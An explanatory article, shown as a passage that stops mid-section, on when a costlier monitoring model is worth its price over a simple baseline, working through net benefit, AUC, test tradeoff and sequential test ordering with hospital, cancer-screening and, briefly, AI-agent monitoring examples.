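# When a complex monitoring model is worth its cost over a simple baseline

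## What is being compared, and why is a simple baseline the yardstick?

A monitor is a model or rule that scores cases so that a person or another program can intervene in those that score high. Hospitals use monitors to find patients who are about to deteriorate. AI companies use them to find conversations or automated tasks in which a model is doing damage or helping someone else do it. Anyone who builds a monitor has to decide how much data it will use. A hospital can score each patient once, at admission, from age, diagnosis and the first blood results, or it can record heart rate and breathing continuously for days and update the score every minute. A company that offers an AI agent (a language model that carries out long tasks on its own by running commands and opening files) can check only the user's first request, or it can pay for a second model to read everything the agent does.

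The admission score and the check on the first request are both static baselines, meaning predictions made once from what the hospital or the company knows at the start. A content-free baseline is cruder still. It uses only length, position, elapsed time or counts, and ignores what the record contains. An example is flagging any agent run longer than 200 steps. The costlier monitor usually predicts somewhat better than either kind of baseline, but whether the improvement is large enough depends on what exactly the extra money buys.

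### What "complex" covers

The word "complex" runs together three separate purchases.

A monitor can use additional kinds of data. A patient monitor can add a blood test to the pulse, and a monitor for an AI model can add readings of the model's internal activations to its text. A new kind of data needs a sensor or a test and staff to maintain it, and collecting data about people takes away some of their privacy. The test itself can also do harm. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) lists unnecessary procedures, incidental findings and expense among the harms of needless testing.

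A monitor can also collect the same data more often. If a ward records the pulse every minute instead of once a shift, storage and computation grow with the number of readings. The extra readings also create more chances for false alarms, and a nurse has to respond to each one. That staff time is easy to leave out of a budget because no vendor bills for it.

Or the monitor can run a more complex algorithm on the data it already has, such as a neural network in place of a weighted sum. The patient notices no difference, but the hospital pays for computation and upkeep and gives up a rule that a doctor could check by hand.

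All of these need labels, which means somebody has to find out how past cases ended, and do so again whenever the population changes. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) describes lenders who update their rules for predicting default every few months because their customers change and the old rules get worse.

Hospitals often change several parts of a monitoring system at once. Replacing a weighted sum calculated at admission with a neural network that uses bedside sensors changes the kinds of data, how often they are collected, and the algorithm. If the new system does better, the hospital can't tell which of these changes is worth continuing to pay for. Running the old weighted sum on the new data, and the neural network on the old data, would largely show which changes helped.

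### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate, and flags 130. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, the share of events that the monitor flags, is 35 of 50, or 70%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are events, is 35 of 130, or 27%. So nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the monitor flags only 10% of harmless cases.

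Accuracy is a poor guide here. The monitor classifies 890 of the 1,000 patients correctly (89%), but a rule that never flags anybody classifies 950 correctly (95%).

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. On a ward where only 5 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same monitor, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, would flag 35 patients who deteriorate and 995 who do not out of every 10,000. Its precision would fall to about 3%, and the nurses would probably stop responding to its alerts.

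Most monitors produce a graded score and set off an alarm when it exceeds a chosen level. Lowering that level raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The AUC (AUROC in some papers) summarizes performance over all possible levels. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The flag in the table can serve as an example if we treat it as a score with two values. Pairing each patient who deteriorates with each who does not gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. In 29,925 of them, only the deteriorating patient has a flag. In another 16,150, the two patients tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (29,925 + 8,075) / 47,500 = 0.80.

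The AUC depends only on rank order, which is a known weakness. Cook points out that a new model can reorder many low-risk patients without changing the estimates for anyone a doctor would treat. It can also change the estimates for those patients a great deal while barely changing the ranks, and Cook thinks this is more likely. A gain of 0.02 in AUC may therefore be very useful or of no use.

### Better than what?

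Weather forecasters ran into the problem of the missing comparison early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for statements such as "70% chance of rain". For each occasion, take the probability that the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result. Add these up and average over the occasions:

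P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the forecast probability of outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Ten real forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19.

That number is hard to judge without another to compare it with. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to forecast 30% every time, which scores 0.42. In practice, such a forecaster would not know the 30% in advance and would use the long-run frequency of rain. Brier supposed this was 20%, which scores 0.44.

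Forecasters later turned this kind of comparison into a ratio, the skill score. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines it as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring:

skill = (forecast − reference) / (perfect − reference)

The skill of Brier's ten forecasts against the climate figure is (0.19 − 0.44) / (0 − 0.44), or 57%. Suppose a simple rule, such as "the same as yesterday", had scored 0.22 on the same occasions. The forecasts' skill against that rule would be 14%.

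The yardstick is a simple baseline because a complex model's gain over guessing includes the gain that a cheaper, simpler rule would have delivered anyway, and the buyer of the complex model ends up paying extra for that part.

Wheatcroft objects to the ratio itself. Perfection is usually out of reach for reasons the forecaster cannot control, so a low skill score can suggest room for improvement where there is none. The ratio is also biased in small samples. In an idealised case with two equally accurate systems and ten forecasts, the expected skill score is −25% when it should be zero. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores. The difference is also more useful for deciding what to buy, because costs depend on the number of patients and alarms, not on how close the forecasts come to perfection.

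### The record of simple rules

Simple baselines would make a dull yardstick if they were easy to beat. Often they have not been.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied weighted sums whose weights were not fitted to the outcome. One example involved 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty later rated. A regression on exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.38 with those ratings when tested on students not used to fit it. Putting the three numbers on a common scale and adding them gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgment correlated 0.19 with the ratings, though that figure rests on only 23 of the students.

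Adding predictors with equal weights can beat fitting the weights because fitted weights pick up the noise in a small sample, and because the choice of weights matters less than people expect. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for this. Equal weights lose their advantage at somewhere around 15 to 20 cases per predictor. With 861 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores each, the fitted regression scored 0.46 and equal weights scored 0.34. Adding also requires that a higher value of each predictor is always better or always worse. Body temperature doesn't meet that condition unless it is recoded as distance from normal.

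In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) tested 1R, a program that classifies cases using only the single attribute that best sorts the training cases. On 16 standard data sets, 1R was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4, then a leading program for growing decision trees. Two data sets account for much of that gap, which averaged 3.1 points on the other 14. On two of the medical data sets, breast cancer and hepatitis, hardly any published method beat always guessing the more common outcome by more than two points.

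The two failures were large. On a set of chess endgames, 1R got 67.6% right and C4 got 99.2%. Some of the pattern in the chess data lies in combinations of features, which a one-variable rule cannot express. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, reported that adding one more test to a tree raised its accuracy on these data from 66.1% to 86.9%. He advised starting with the simplest rule and trying a more complex one only when the simple one proves unacceptable, since nobody can tell beforehand how much of a problem one variable will capture.

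Hand turned findings like these into a general argument. He drew ten data sets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, a weighted sum that dates from the 1930s, with the best result he could find in the literature for each. The weighted sum achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the largest class. On the Pima diabetes data, guessing gave 35.0% errors, the weighted sum 22.1% and the best method 19.8%.

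He then argued that even the remaining gain may vanish in use. Using a British bank's records, he compared how well a weighted sum and a decision tree predicted which borrowers would default. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank needed two years to learn how its first few thousand had turned out. By then it was considering roughly its 40,000th applicant, so the tree's best period would have passed before the bank could deploy it.

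In *Comment*, a reply to Hand, the statistician Jerome Friedman (2006) accepted most of Hand's premises but rejected his conclusion. In more than half of the ten data sets, the weighted sum made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and in one it made nearly six times as many (8.3% against 1.4%). He pointed out that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail, whatever share of the "available improvement" the program has captured. He also thought that newer methods had a real advantage in science and engineering, where the boundary between classes is often complicated. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed about the zip codes but added that handwriting presumably changes little from year to year.

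Friedman seems right that a buyer should judge a model by how many errors it makes and what they cost. Hand's point about drift still holds, because the errors that matter are those on future cases.

None of it settles the hospital's choice, though. Dawes, Holte and Hand mostly held the data fixed and varied the algorithm, while the case for streaming vital signs rests on having more data. Here Hand offers some algebra. Suppose that each predictor has correlation τ with the outcome and ρ with every other predictor. His formula simplifies so that d predictors together explain this share of the variance in the outcome:

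dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If each predictor's correlation with the outcome is τ = 0.5 and the predictors are unrelated to one another, each explains 25% of the variance, and four explain all of it. If the correlation between predictors is ρ = 0.5, the first explains 25%, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4. At ρ = 0.9, which is perhaps the correlation between heart-rate readings a minute apart, the second adds just over one point.

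The weak assumption is that all the readings are equally informative. A pulse taken an hour before a collapse surely carries more information about it than one taken at admission three days earlier, and the whole case for continuous monitoring depends on that difference. Only measurement can show how large the difference is.

Anyone who proposes a complex monitor has to show two things. The first is that it beats the simple baseline on cases not used to build it, because, as Cook warns, adding variables always appears to help on the data used for fitting. The second is that the improvement is large enough to justify the extra data collection, processing and alarms. Judging this requires a common unit for caught events and false alarms, such as the measure statisticians call net benefit.

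## How large must the gain be to pay for the extra data?

Net benefit starts from a decision about a single patient. An alarm goes off, and a nurse can respond to it or carry on with other work. If the patient really is deteriorating, responding gains something, which we can call P. If the patient is fine, responding loses something, L, which is mostly the nurse's time and the patient's sleep. For a patient whose risk of deteriorating is p, the expected gain from responding is pP and the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set the two equal to find the risk at which it makes no difference whether the nurse goes:

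p / (1 − p) = L / P, so p = L / (L + P)

This is the threshold probability, and the nurse should respond only to patients whose risk is above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to P. If the loss from a needless response (L) is a ninth of the gain from a useful one (P), the threshold is 10%, whether the hospital measures them in dollars or hours. The same calculation applies to a company that can pause an AI agent's run for review, where L is the user's delay and P is the damage avoided.

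Hardly anyone can put a figure on L and P separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10% and implicitly considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

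### From one patient to a thousand

To score a monitor on n patients, let it flag everyone whose predicted risk is above the threshold. Each true positive (TP) gains P and each false positive (FP) loses L. Add these up, then divide by P and by n:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven deteriorating patients in every hundred with no false alarms. A ward with no alarms scores 0. A ward that responds to every patient scores the base rate of deterioration minus a penalty for responding to patients who were not deteriorating. A monitor that doesn't score higher than both isn't worth having, even if it's free.

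In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate and the risk threshold is 10%, so each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. The admission model scores each patient once, while the streaming model keeps updating the score from bedside sensors.

| Per 1,000 patients | Admission model | Streaming model |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 30 | 35 |
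| False alarms | 190 | 180 |
| Net benefit | 0.030 − 0.190/9 = 0.0089 | 0.035 − 0.180/9 = 0.0150 |

Responding to all 1,000 patients would score −0.056, so both models are better than either default. The streaming model's gain over the admission model is 0.0061, or 6.1 net true positives per 1,000 patients. Five of these are the extra patients it finds, and the other 1.1 come from its ten fewer false alarms. The hospital therefore has to stream data from 164 patients to gain one net true positive.

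A monitor's net benefit is positive exactly when its precision is above the threshold. Here the precisions are 13.6% and 16.3%, so the admission model's net benefit is positive at a threshold of 10%, but not by much.

### Why a higher AUC may be worth nothing

As Cook pointed out, a new model can reorder low-risk patients without changing anything for the patients a doctor would treat. This reordering doesn't affect net benefit, but it can raise the AUC a good deal.

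A new model can raise the AUC without changing the net benefit. The admission model leaves 780 patients unflagged, 20 of whom go on to deteriorate. Suppose it ranks these 780 no better than chance, and a new model gives every flagged patient the same score but ranks the unflagged ones better, so that a patient who deteriorates outranks one who doesn't in 75% of pairs instead of 50%. There are 20 × 760 = 15,200 such pairs, and the new model ranks 3,800 more of them correctly. The whole ward has 47,500 pairs, so this raises the AUC by 0.08, which most journals would consider a large improvement. But no patient crosses the threshold, so the nurses get alarms for the same 220 patients and the net benefit is still 0.0089.

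*Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* makes the related objection that, in screening, most of the AUC comes from alarm levels that produce far more false positives than a practical programme could accept.

A model with a higher AUC can even lead to worse decisions. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer model whose predictions are all divided by ten. This doesn't change how the patients are ranked, so the AUC stays the same, but a man whose real risk is 40% is told it is 4% and decides against a biopsy. Net benefit reflects this error because it is calculated by comparing each predicted risk with the threshold.

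The choice of alarm level can spoil a good model in the same way. Researchers often set it where sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate by the widest margin, which amounts to putting the threshold at the base rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried this on data from the Framingham Heart Study, where 30% of the people they analysed had died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The rule put the alarm level at a risk of 30.6%. Using the model at this level was worse than treating nobody or treating everybody if a doctor's own threshold was some way above or below it.

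### What the hospital gets for its money

The streaming model is worth using when its gain in net benefit, multiplied by the value of one true positive, exceeds its cost per patient. If the hospital values a true positive at $5,000, the gain is worth 0.0061 × $5,000, or about $31 per patient.

The $5,000 is P from the first formula, so a 10% threshold implies that each needless response costs $5,000/9, or $556. That is a lot for twenty minutes of a nurse's time. A hospital that finds it absurd would have to change either the threshold or the $5,000. Adding the work of answering alarms to the cost of the streaming model would count that work twice, since the threshold already accounts for it.

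What remains is the cost of the data. Say that sensors, storage and computation come to $12 for each patient, and that licences and an engineer to look after the system cost $100,000 a year however many patients there are. Each patient then contributes $31 − $12, or about $19, towards the fixed cost:

break-even = $100,000 / ($30.56 − $12) ≈ 5,400 patients a year

With the same model and accuracy, a hospital with 2,000 patients a year would lose about $63,000, and one with 10,000 would gain about $86,000. If the running cost were above $31 per patient, a hospital would not break even with any number of patients.

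The costs a hospital should count depend on when it does the calculation. If the beds already have sensors for another purpose, only the extra storage and computation count. A hospital with 3,000 patients that has already paid this year's $100,000 should keep the system on until the contract ends, even though buying it was a mistake, because each patient still brings in more than $12.

Collecting data can have drawbacks besides its price, and an adjustment called test harm can account for them. Vickers and colleagues trace it to *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006), which introduced the method of that name. The investigator asks how many patients it would be acceptable to test to find one true case if the test were perfect. The test harm is one divided by that number, and it is subtracted from the net benefit. At $12 a patient and $5,000 a case, the number is about 417 patients,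 so the test harm is 0.0024 and the gain shrinks from 0.0061 to 0.0037. For a painful test, or one with a risk of infection, a doctor might accept testing only 50 patients to find one case. The test harm would then be 0.02, more than three times the streaming model's gain of 0.0061.

All these figures are less certain than they look. If the streaming model had found 33 patients in its evaluation instead of 35, the gain would be worth about $21 a patient, and break-even would rise to 11,700. A hospital that has to commit $100,000 first therefore has reason to pay for a larger trial before it signs. Under classical decision theory, it would take the option with the higher expected value despite this uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a traveller choosing between two bus routes home, who should take the one with the shorter average time whether or not the difference is statistically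 significant. But the two buses cost the same, and the traveller can switch the next day. The guide also accepts confidence intervals as a way of deciding whether more research is needed.

### Baker's test tradeoff

Many people balk at valuing a true positive at $5,000. The statistician Stuart Baker instead reports how much data collection it takes to gain one. *Evaluating a New Marker for Risk Prediction Using the Test Tradeoff* (Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2012) defines the test tradeoff of an added marker as the smallest number of tests that must be traded for one true positive for net benefit to increase. It equals one divided by the gain in net benefit, so in the invented hospital it is 164. The manager then has to judge only whether one more true positive, with no additional false alarms, is worth streaming data from 164 patients, which costs about $1,960 at $12 each.

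Baker (2017), in *The summary test tradeoff*, also writes it in a form that separates the model from the ward:

test tradeoff = 1 / (base rate × gain in relative utility)

Relative utility is the share of a perfect model's net benefit that the actual model achieves, much like the skill score for weather forecasts. This definition applies when the base rate is below the threshold, so that having no alarms is the better default. In the invented hospital, a perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.05. The admission model achieves 18% of that and the streaming model 30%, an improvement of 0.122 before rounding. This again gives 1 / (0.05 × 0.122) = 164 patients per true positive. On a ward where a tenth as many patients deteriorate, the same improvement in relative utility would need 1,640 patients per true positive, which is part of the difficulty with very rare harms.

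Published papers often report AUCs and nothing from which a reader could work out net benefit. For these cases, Baker (2018), in *Simple Decision-Analytic Functions of the AUC*, offers an approximation to the minimum test tradeoff:

minimum ≈ 1 / (base rate × [H(AUC of richer model) − H(AUC of simpler model)])

where H(AUC) = AUC − √((1 − AUC)/2)

The formula for the minimum number of tests per correct prediction doesn't include a threshold, so it can only give a rough estimate. It also requires the richer model to have the higher sensitivity at the point where sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate by the most. The minimum is meant for ruling predictors out. If even the minimum is too many tests, the full analysis is unnecessary, but a low minimum doesn't show that the extra data are worth having. Baker applied it to a model of breast cancer risk with seven added genetic variants. The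 minimum was 7,200 sets of variants per correct prediction, which would cost $3.6 million at $500 a set, and Baker concluded that the variants were probably not worth collecting.

The number of tests worth running for one better decision depends on the test. Baker (2024), in *Evaluating Risk Prediction with Data Collection Costs*, suggests that 3,000 invasive tests for one correct prediction of cancer may be too many. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* considers adding cholesterol to a heart disease model based on age and sex. At some thresholds, a doctor would have to use the new model on over 300 patients to avoid one catheterization (threading a tube into the heart's arteries). The paper still concludes that adding cholesterol is worthwhile, because most patients already have a result on file and the test is cheap for the rest.

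Cheap data sometimes bring a large gain. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) uses data from 740 men whose doctors had recommended a biopsy because of a high level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. At a threshold of 15%, a model that used only the PSA level was no better than giving every man a biopsy. Adding the man's age, a rectal examination and the share of PSA that circulates unbound raised net benefit by 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.049). This gain equals one more net true positive for every 33 men, with a confidence interval of about 20 to 59 men.

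### Eighteen genes or seven

MyProstateScore 2.0 is a urine test that measures 18 genes to predict whether a man has high-grade prostate cancer. In *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced it to 7 genes and compared the two tests on 743 men whose data had not been used to develop either one. Both tests also have a version that accounts for prostate size. About 20% of the men had high-grade cancer. Tang and colleagues used Baker's approximation to estimate how many 18-gene tests would be needed to gain one true positive.

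| | AUC, 18 genes | AUC, 7 genes | Tests per true positive | Range from data cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prostate size | 0.807 | 0.784 | 122.0 | 85.5 to 214.7 |
| With prostate size | 0.818 | 0.806 | 229.5 | 125.9 to 1,368.8 |

The last column reflects a source of uncertainty that most studies leave out. Researchers must clean raw gene readings before fitting a model, and there are several reasonable ways to treat missing values or outliers. Tang and colleagues tried four and found that the choice moved the AUC by one or two percentage points. A shift that small hardly matters for judging whether the tests work, but it matters for the test tradeoff, which depends on the small gap between two AUCs and grows very fast as that gap closes. Both ranges in the table match what Baker's formula gives if the 7-gene test's AUC moves up or down by 0.01. With prostate size in the model,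 raising that AUC by 0.01 shrinks the gap from 0.012 to 0.002 and increases the test tradeoff from 230 tests to 1,369.

The figures of 122 and 229.5 are probably too favourable to the 18-gene test. Doctors would use either test to rule cancer out, so Tang and colleagues also compared them at an alarm level that catches 95% of high-grade cancers. Of the 592 men without such a cancer, the 18-gene test would have spared 219 a biopsy and the 7-gene test 188. If a needless biopsy counts one-ninth as much as a missed cancer, sparing those 31 extra men is equivalent to finding 3.4 more true positives, or one for every 216 men tested. With prostate size included, the 18-gene test would have spared 240 men and the 7-gene test 241, so the eleven extra genes gave no benefit at that alarm level, however many men were tested.

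Tang and colleagues conclude that the 18-gene test isn't worth the cost of collecting the data. Their conclusion is convincing for the version that includes prostate size. For the version without it, the answer depends on the price of the extra genes, because the patient gives a urine sample and the laboratory runs a test either way. If the eleven extra genes added $20 per test (an invented figure), the 216 tests needed to find each net cancer would cost an extra $4,320, which many health services would probably pay. If they added $500 per test, the extra cost would be $108,000.

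### Blood tests for lung cancer risk

England's lung screening programme invites people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked to answer questions about their health, and offers a CT scan to those whose risk of lung cancer over the next six years is at least 1.51%. In *The value of blood-based measures of liver function and urate*, Horsfall, Clarke and colleagues (2023) examined whether the programme should take more measurements before offering a scan. They used records of 106,738 current and former smokers from UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers, and costed the phone call with the questions at £20.57 and the scan at £92.77. In their scheme, only the 22,109 people whose answers put their risk at 1.51% or more have further tests and receive a new score.

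| | Questions only | Plus blood tests | Plus breathing test | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.705 | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| Extra cost per person re-scored | none | £7.16 | £63.42 | £70.58 |
| People sent for a scan | 22,109 | 18,599 | 18,930 | 17,468 |
| Of these, diagnosed within six years | 819 | 757 | 765 | 753 |
| Cost per cancer found at first scan | £25,926 | £26,944 | £34,993 | £35,701 |

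(The AUC here is a version for outcomes that arrive over time, and the breathing-test models also use alcohol intake and waist size.)

The blood tests improved the AUC by 0.02 and made each cancer £1,018 more expensive to find. On these unit costs, the programme would still spend less in total, about £4.08 million instead of £4.25 million, because the blood tests are cheap and save 3,510 scans. But 62 of the people who would no longer be scanned went on to develop lung cancer. The analysis assumes that a first scan catches a fifth of such cases, so the programme would find about 12 fewer cancers. It would save roughly £13,500 for each cancer missed, compared with the £26,000 it otherwise spends to find one.

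Those 62 cases are 1.8% of the 3,510 people, which is above the programme's 1.51% threshold for a scan. The group should therefore have been scanned, although the excess is small enough to be chance. At that threshold, adding the blood tests reduces net benefit by the equivalent of about nine true positives across all 106,738 people, before counting the cost of testing. Adding both sets of measurements increases it by about four, which is also well within chance. Even if those four are real, gaining each one would mean giving over 5,000 people both a blood test and a breathing test, at a cost of about £380,000.

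A better AUC can lead to this because the scheme gives new scores only to people who are already above the line, so the extra tests can only take people off the list. Smokers whose answers wrongly put their risk at 1.2% are left off, whatever their blood would have shown. Testing the blood of all 106,738 people might have found some of them, but it would have cost about £764,000 instead of £158,000. Horsfall and colleagues advise against the blood tests, which seems right for the scheme they modelled but doesn't rule out every other way of using them.

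They are more careful about the breathing test, because it showed signs of obstructive lung disease in 35% of people who had no diagnosis of lung disease, and the cost per lung cancer doesn't include the value of finding those people. The cost also depended far more on where the programme screens than on which model it uses. With the questions alone, finding a cancer cost £19,883 among the most deprived fifth of participants and £48,527 among the least deprived fifth.

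### Objections

People have different thresholds. A man with young children may want a biopsy at a risk of 5%, while an older man who dreads the procedure may refuse it at 15%. The usual solution is a decision curve, which shows net benefit over the whole range of thresholds that reasonable people hold. If the larger model has the higher net benefit throughout that range, people don't have to agree on a threshold. In the Framingham data, Rousson and Zumbrunn compared a model that used only cholesterol with one that added sex, age, body mass index and two blood pressure readings. The larger model was clearly better for thresholds between about 20% and 50%, but at 15% the two were hard to tell apart on the usual net benefit scale. The difference at 15% becomes visible if one counts needless treatments avoided, because each true positive is worth 5.7 of those at that threshold.

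Agreement about which model is better doesn't settle whether to buy it, because the dollar value of the gain varies more with the threshold than the ranking does. In the invented hospital, if a needless response still costs $556 and the alarms stay the same, a threshold of 5% implies that a true positive is worth about $10,600. The streaming model's gain is then worth $58 a patient, and the model breaks even at 2,200 patients a year. At a threshold of 12.5%, the gain is worth $25 a patient, and the model breaks even at 7,700 patients a year. A hospital with 5,000 patients a year would therefore have to decide which threshold it believes is right before deciding whether to buy the model.

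There may also be too few nurses to respond to everyone above the threshold. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026) note in *Partial VOROS* that an American intensive care unit has on average 11.8 patients for each doctor, so if all the alarms went off at once, most patients would have to wait. Staff may also insist on a minimum precision. The paper cites a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea, whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be real. Both models in the invented hospital have much lower precision than that.

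Ratigan and colleagues deal with this by comparing models only at alarm levels that produce no more alarms than staff can handle and at least the precision they will accept. The same can be done with net benefit. Suppose that nurses can respond to 100 alarms per 1,000 patients, and that 17 of the 100 patients the admission model scores highest deteriorate, compared with 21 of the streaming model's top 100. The four extra true positives and four fewer false alarms raise net benefit by 0.0044. This gain is worth $22 a patient, and break-even rises from 5,400 patients to 9,800. A shortage of staff can therefore make better data harder to justify. If the nurses insist on a precision of 28.5%, neither model is acceptable even at 100 alarms, and the hospital would have to raise the alarm level further and count again.

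The $5,000 is the most doubtful number in the calculation because it depends on the assumption that responding does some good. Vickers and colleagues reply that the threshold already includes the effect of treatment. In their example, 1% of people who take a drug to prevent heart attacks have a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking only for people whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

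That is correct, but it requires knowing how well the treatment works, which can't be learned from the data used to test a prediction model. In the invented hospital, suppose that responding to any patient costs $556 and prevents one in ten deteriorations among patients who really are deteriorating, and that each one prevented is worth $55,600. A true positive is then worth the $5,000 used earlier. If responding prevented only one in twenty, a true positive would be worth about $2,200 and the threshold would rise to 20%, above the precision of both models. At its current alarm level, the streaming model would then cost the hospital $22 a patient in wasted responses before it paid anything for data, even though the model's sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUC would be unchanged.

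Flagging the five extra patients may also help less, per patient, than flagging the thirty that the admission model finds. If the streaming model flags them an hour before they collapse, staff may be able to do little for them. A nurse may also have noticed some of them already. Net benefit doesn't reflect these differences because it gives every true positive the same weight. To measure how much the extra alarms help, the hospital would have to run the streaming model for a while and record, for each patient whom only that model flagged, when the alarm came, what the staff already knew and what they did differently because of the alarm.

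## When should data collection stop for a single case?

The calculations so far are for choosing a single set of data to collect from every patient. A hospital can also decide patient by patient, ordering another test only when the result might change that patient's treatment.

### What one more result is worth

The value of a test for one patient is the expected loss from deciding now, minus the expected loss from deciding once the result is in. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the two losses are equal and the test is worth nothing to that decision, however accurate it is. (It may still help with some other decision, as the breathing test did when it revealed undiagnosed lung disease.)

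*Value of Information Lattice* (Bilgic and Getoor, 2014) illustrates this with a small set of invented probabilities. In medical terms, a doctor has to decide whether a patient is ill, and either kind of mistake carries a penalty of 50. The doctor has two tests available, A and B.

| What the doctor knows | Share of patients | Chance of illness | Best guess | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
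| Nothing yet | 100% | 35% | healthy | 17.6 |
| A positive | 60% | 52% | ill | 24.0 |
| A negative | 40% | 10% | healthy | 5.0 |
| B positive | 38% | 43% | healthy | 21.6 |
| B negative | 62% | 30% | healthy | 15.2 |
| A positive, B positive | 18% | 80% | ill | 10.0 |
| A positive, B negative | 42% | 40% | healthy | 20.0 |

After test A, the expected loss is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 5 = 16.4, so A is worth 17.6 − 16.4 = 1.2. Test B on its own is worth 0, even though its AUC of 0.57 is better than chance, because it only moves the risk to 43% or 30%, and the doctor would guess "healthy" either way.

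B becomes useful once a patient has tested positive on A. The risk is now 52%, and a negative B would lower it to 40% and reverse the guess. Ordering B reduces the expected loss from 24 to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17, so B is worth 7. After a negative A, the risk is 10% whatever the result of B, so B is again worth nothing.

### Working back from the last test

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, turn this idea into a rule for tests that come in a fixed order. At each stage the doctor compares the expected loss of acting now with the cost of the next test plus the expected loss after it:

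Vₜ = min{ loss of acting now, cost of next test + expected Vₜ₊₁ }

Vₜ is the lowest total loss the doctor can expect from stage t onwards. After the last test, the doctor can only act, so V is the loss of acting. The calculation starts there and works backwards.

Suppose A costs 2, B costs 4 and A comes first. For a patient with a positive A, acting at once loses 24, while ordering B loses 4 + 17 = 21, so the doctor orders it. For a patient with a negative A, acting loses 5 and ordering B loses 4 + 5 = 9, so the doctor stops. Before either test, acting loses 17.6, and ordering A loses 2 + 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 5 = 16.6. The best plan is therefore to order A for everyone and B only after a positive A. (Bilgic and Getoor's own prices are 5 and 10, at which neither test is worth ordering.)

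A doctor who considered only the next test would have stopped before A, because A costs 2 and is worth only 1.2 by itself. Most of its value lies in showing who should have B. In the extreme case, each of two tests is positive half the time and a patient is ill exactly when the results disagree. Either result alone leaves the risk at 50%, but the two together show whether the patient is ill. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) gives the medical example of a chest X-ray that is informative only after an electrocardiogram. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) describes a measurement that has no bearing on the answer by itself but shows which of the other measurements contains it, so anyone who scores measurements one at a time will never choose it first.

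Bilgic and Getoor address this problem by valuing whole sets of tests, which also suits doctors who order blood tests in batches. The number of possible sets doubles with each added test, so their method leaves out any set containing a test that adds nothing to the others. For a thyroid data set with 20 tests, this reduces 1,048,576 sets to 28,806.

The problem may be uncommon in practice. In *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, Bingham (2026) generated 600 small problems, each with four to six tests whose prices differed by up to a factor of 20. Choosing one test at a time gave the best possible result in 97.3% of them. But these problems were random, whereas doctors design tests to complement one another. Bingham also scored tests by how much they reduce uncertainty, not by whether they change a decision. By that measure, test B has some value from the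 start, so a one-step rule is less likely to overlook it but may also choose tests whose results change nothing.

### Heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer

Foo and Chang tried their approach on four public data sets, fitting a logistic regression at each stage and averaging the results over 1,000 random splits into training and test patients. In three of the data sets, a missed case counts as 5 and a needless treatment as 1, so the threshold probability is 1/6. They measured the burden of testing on the same scale.

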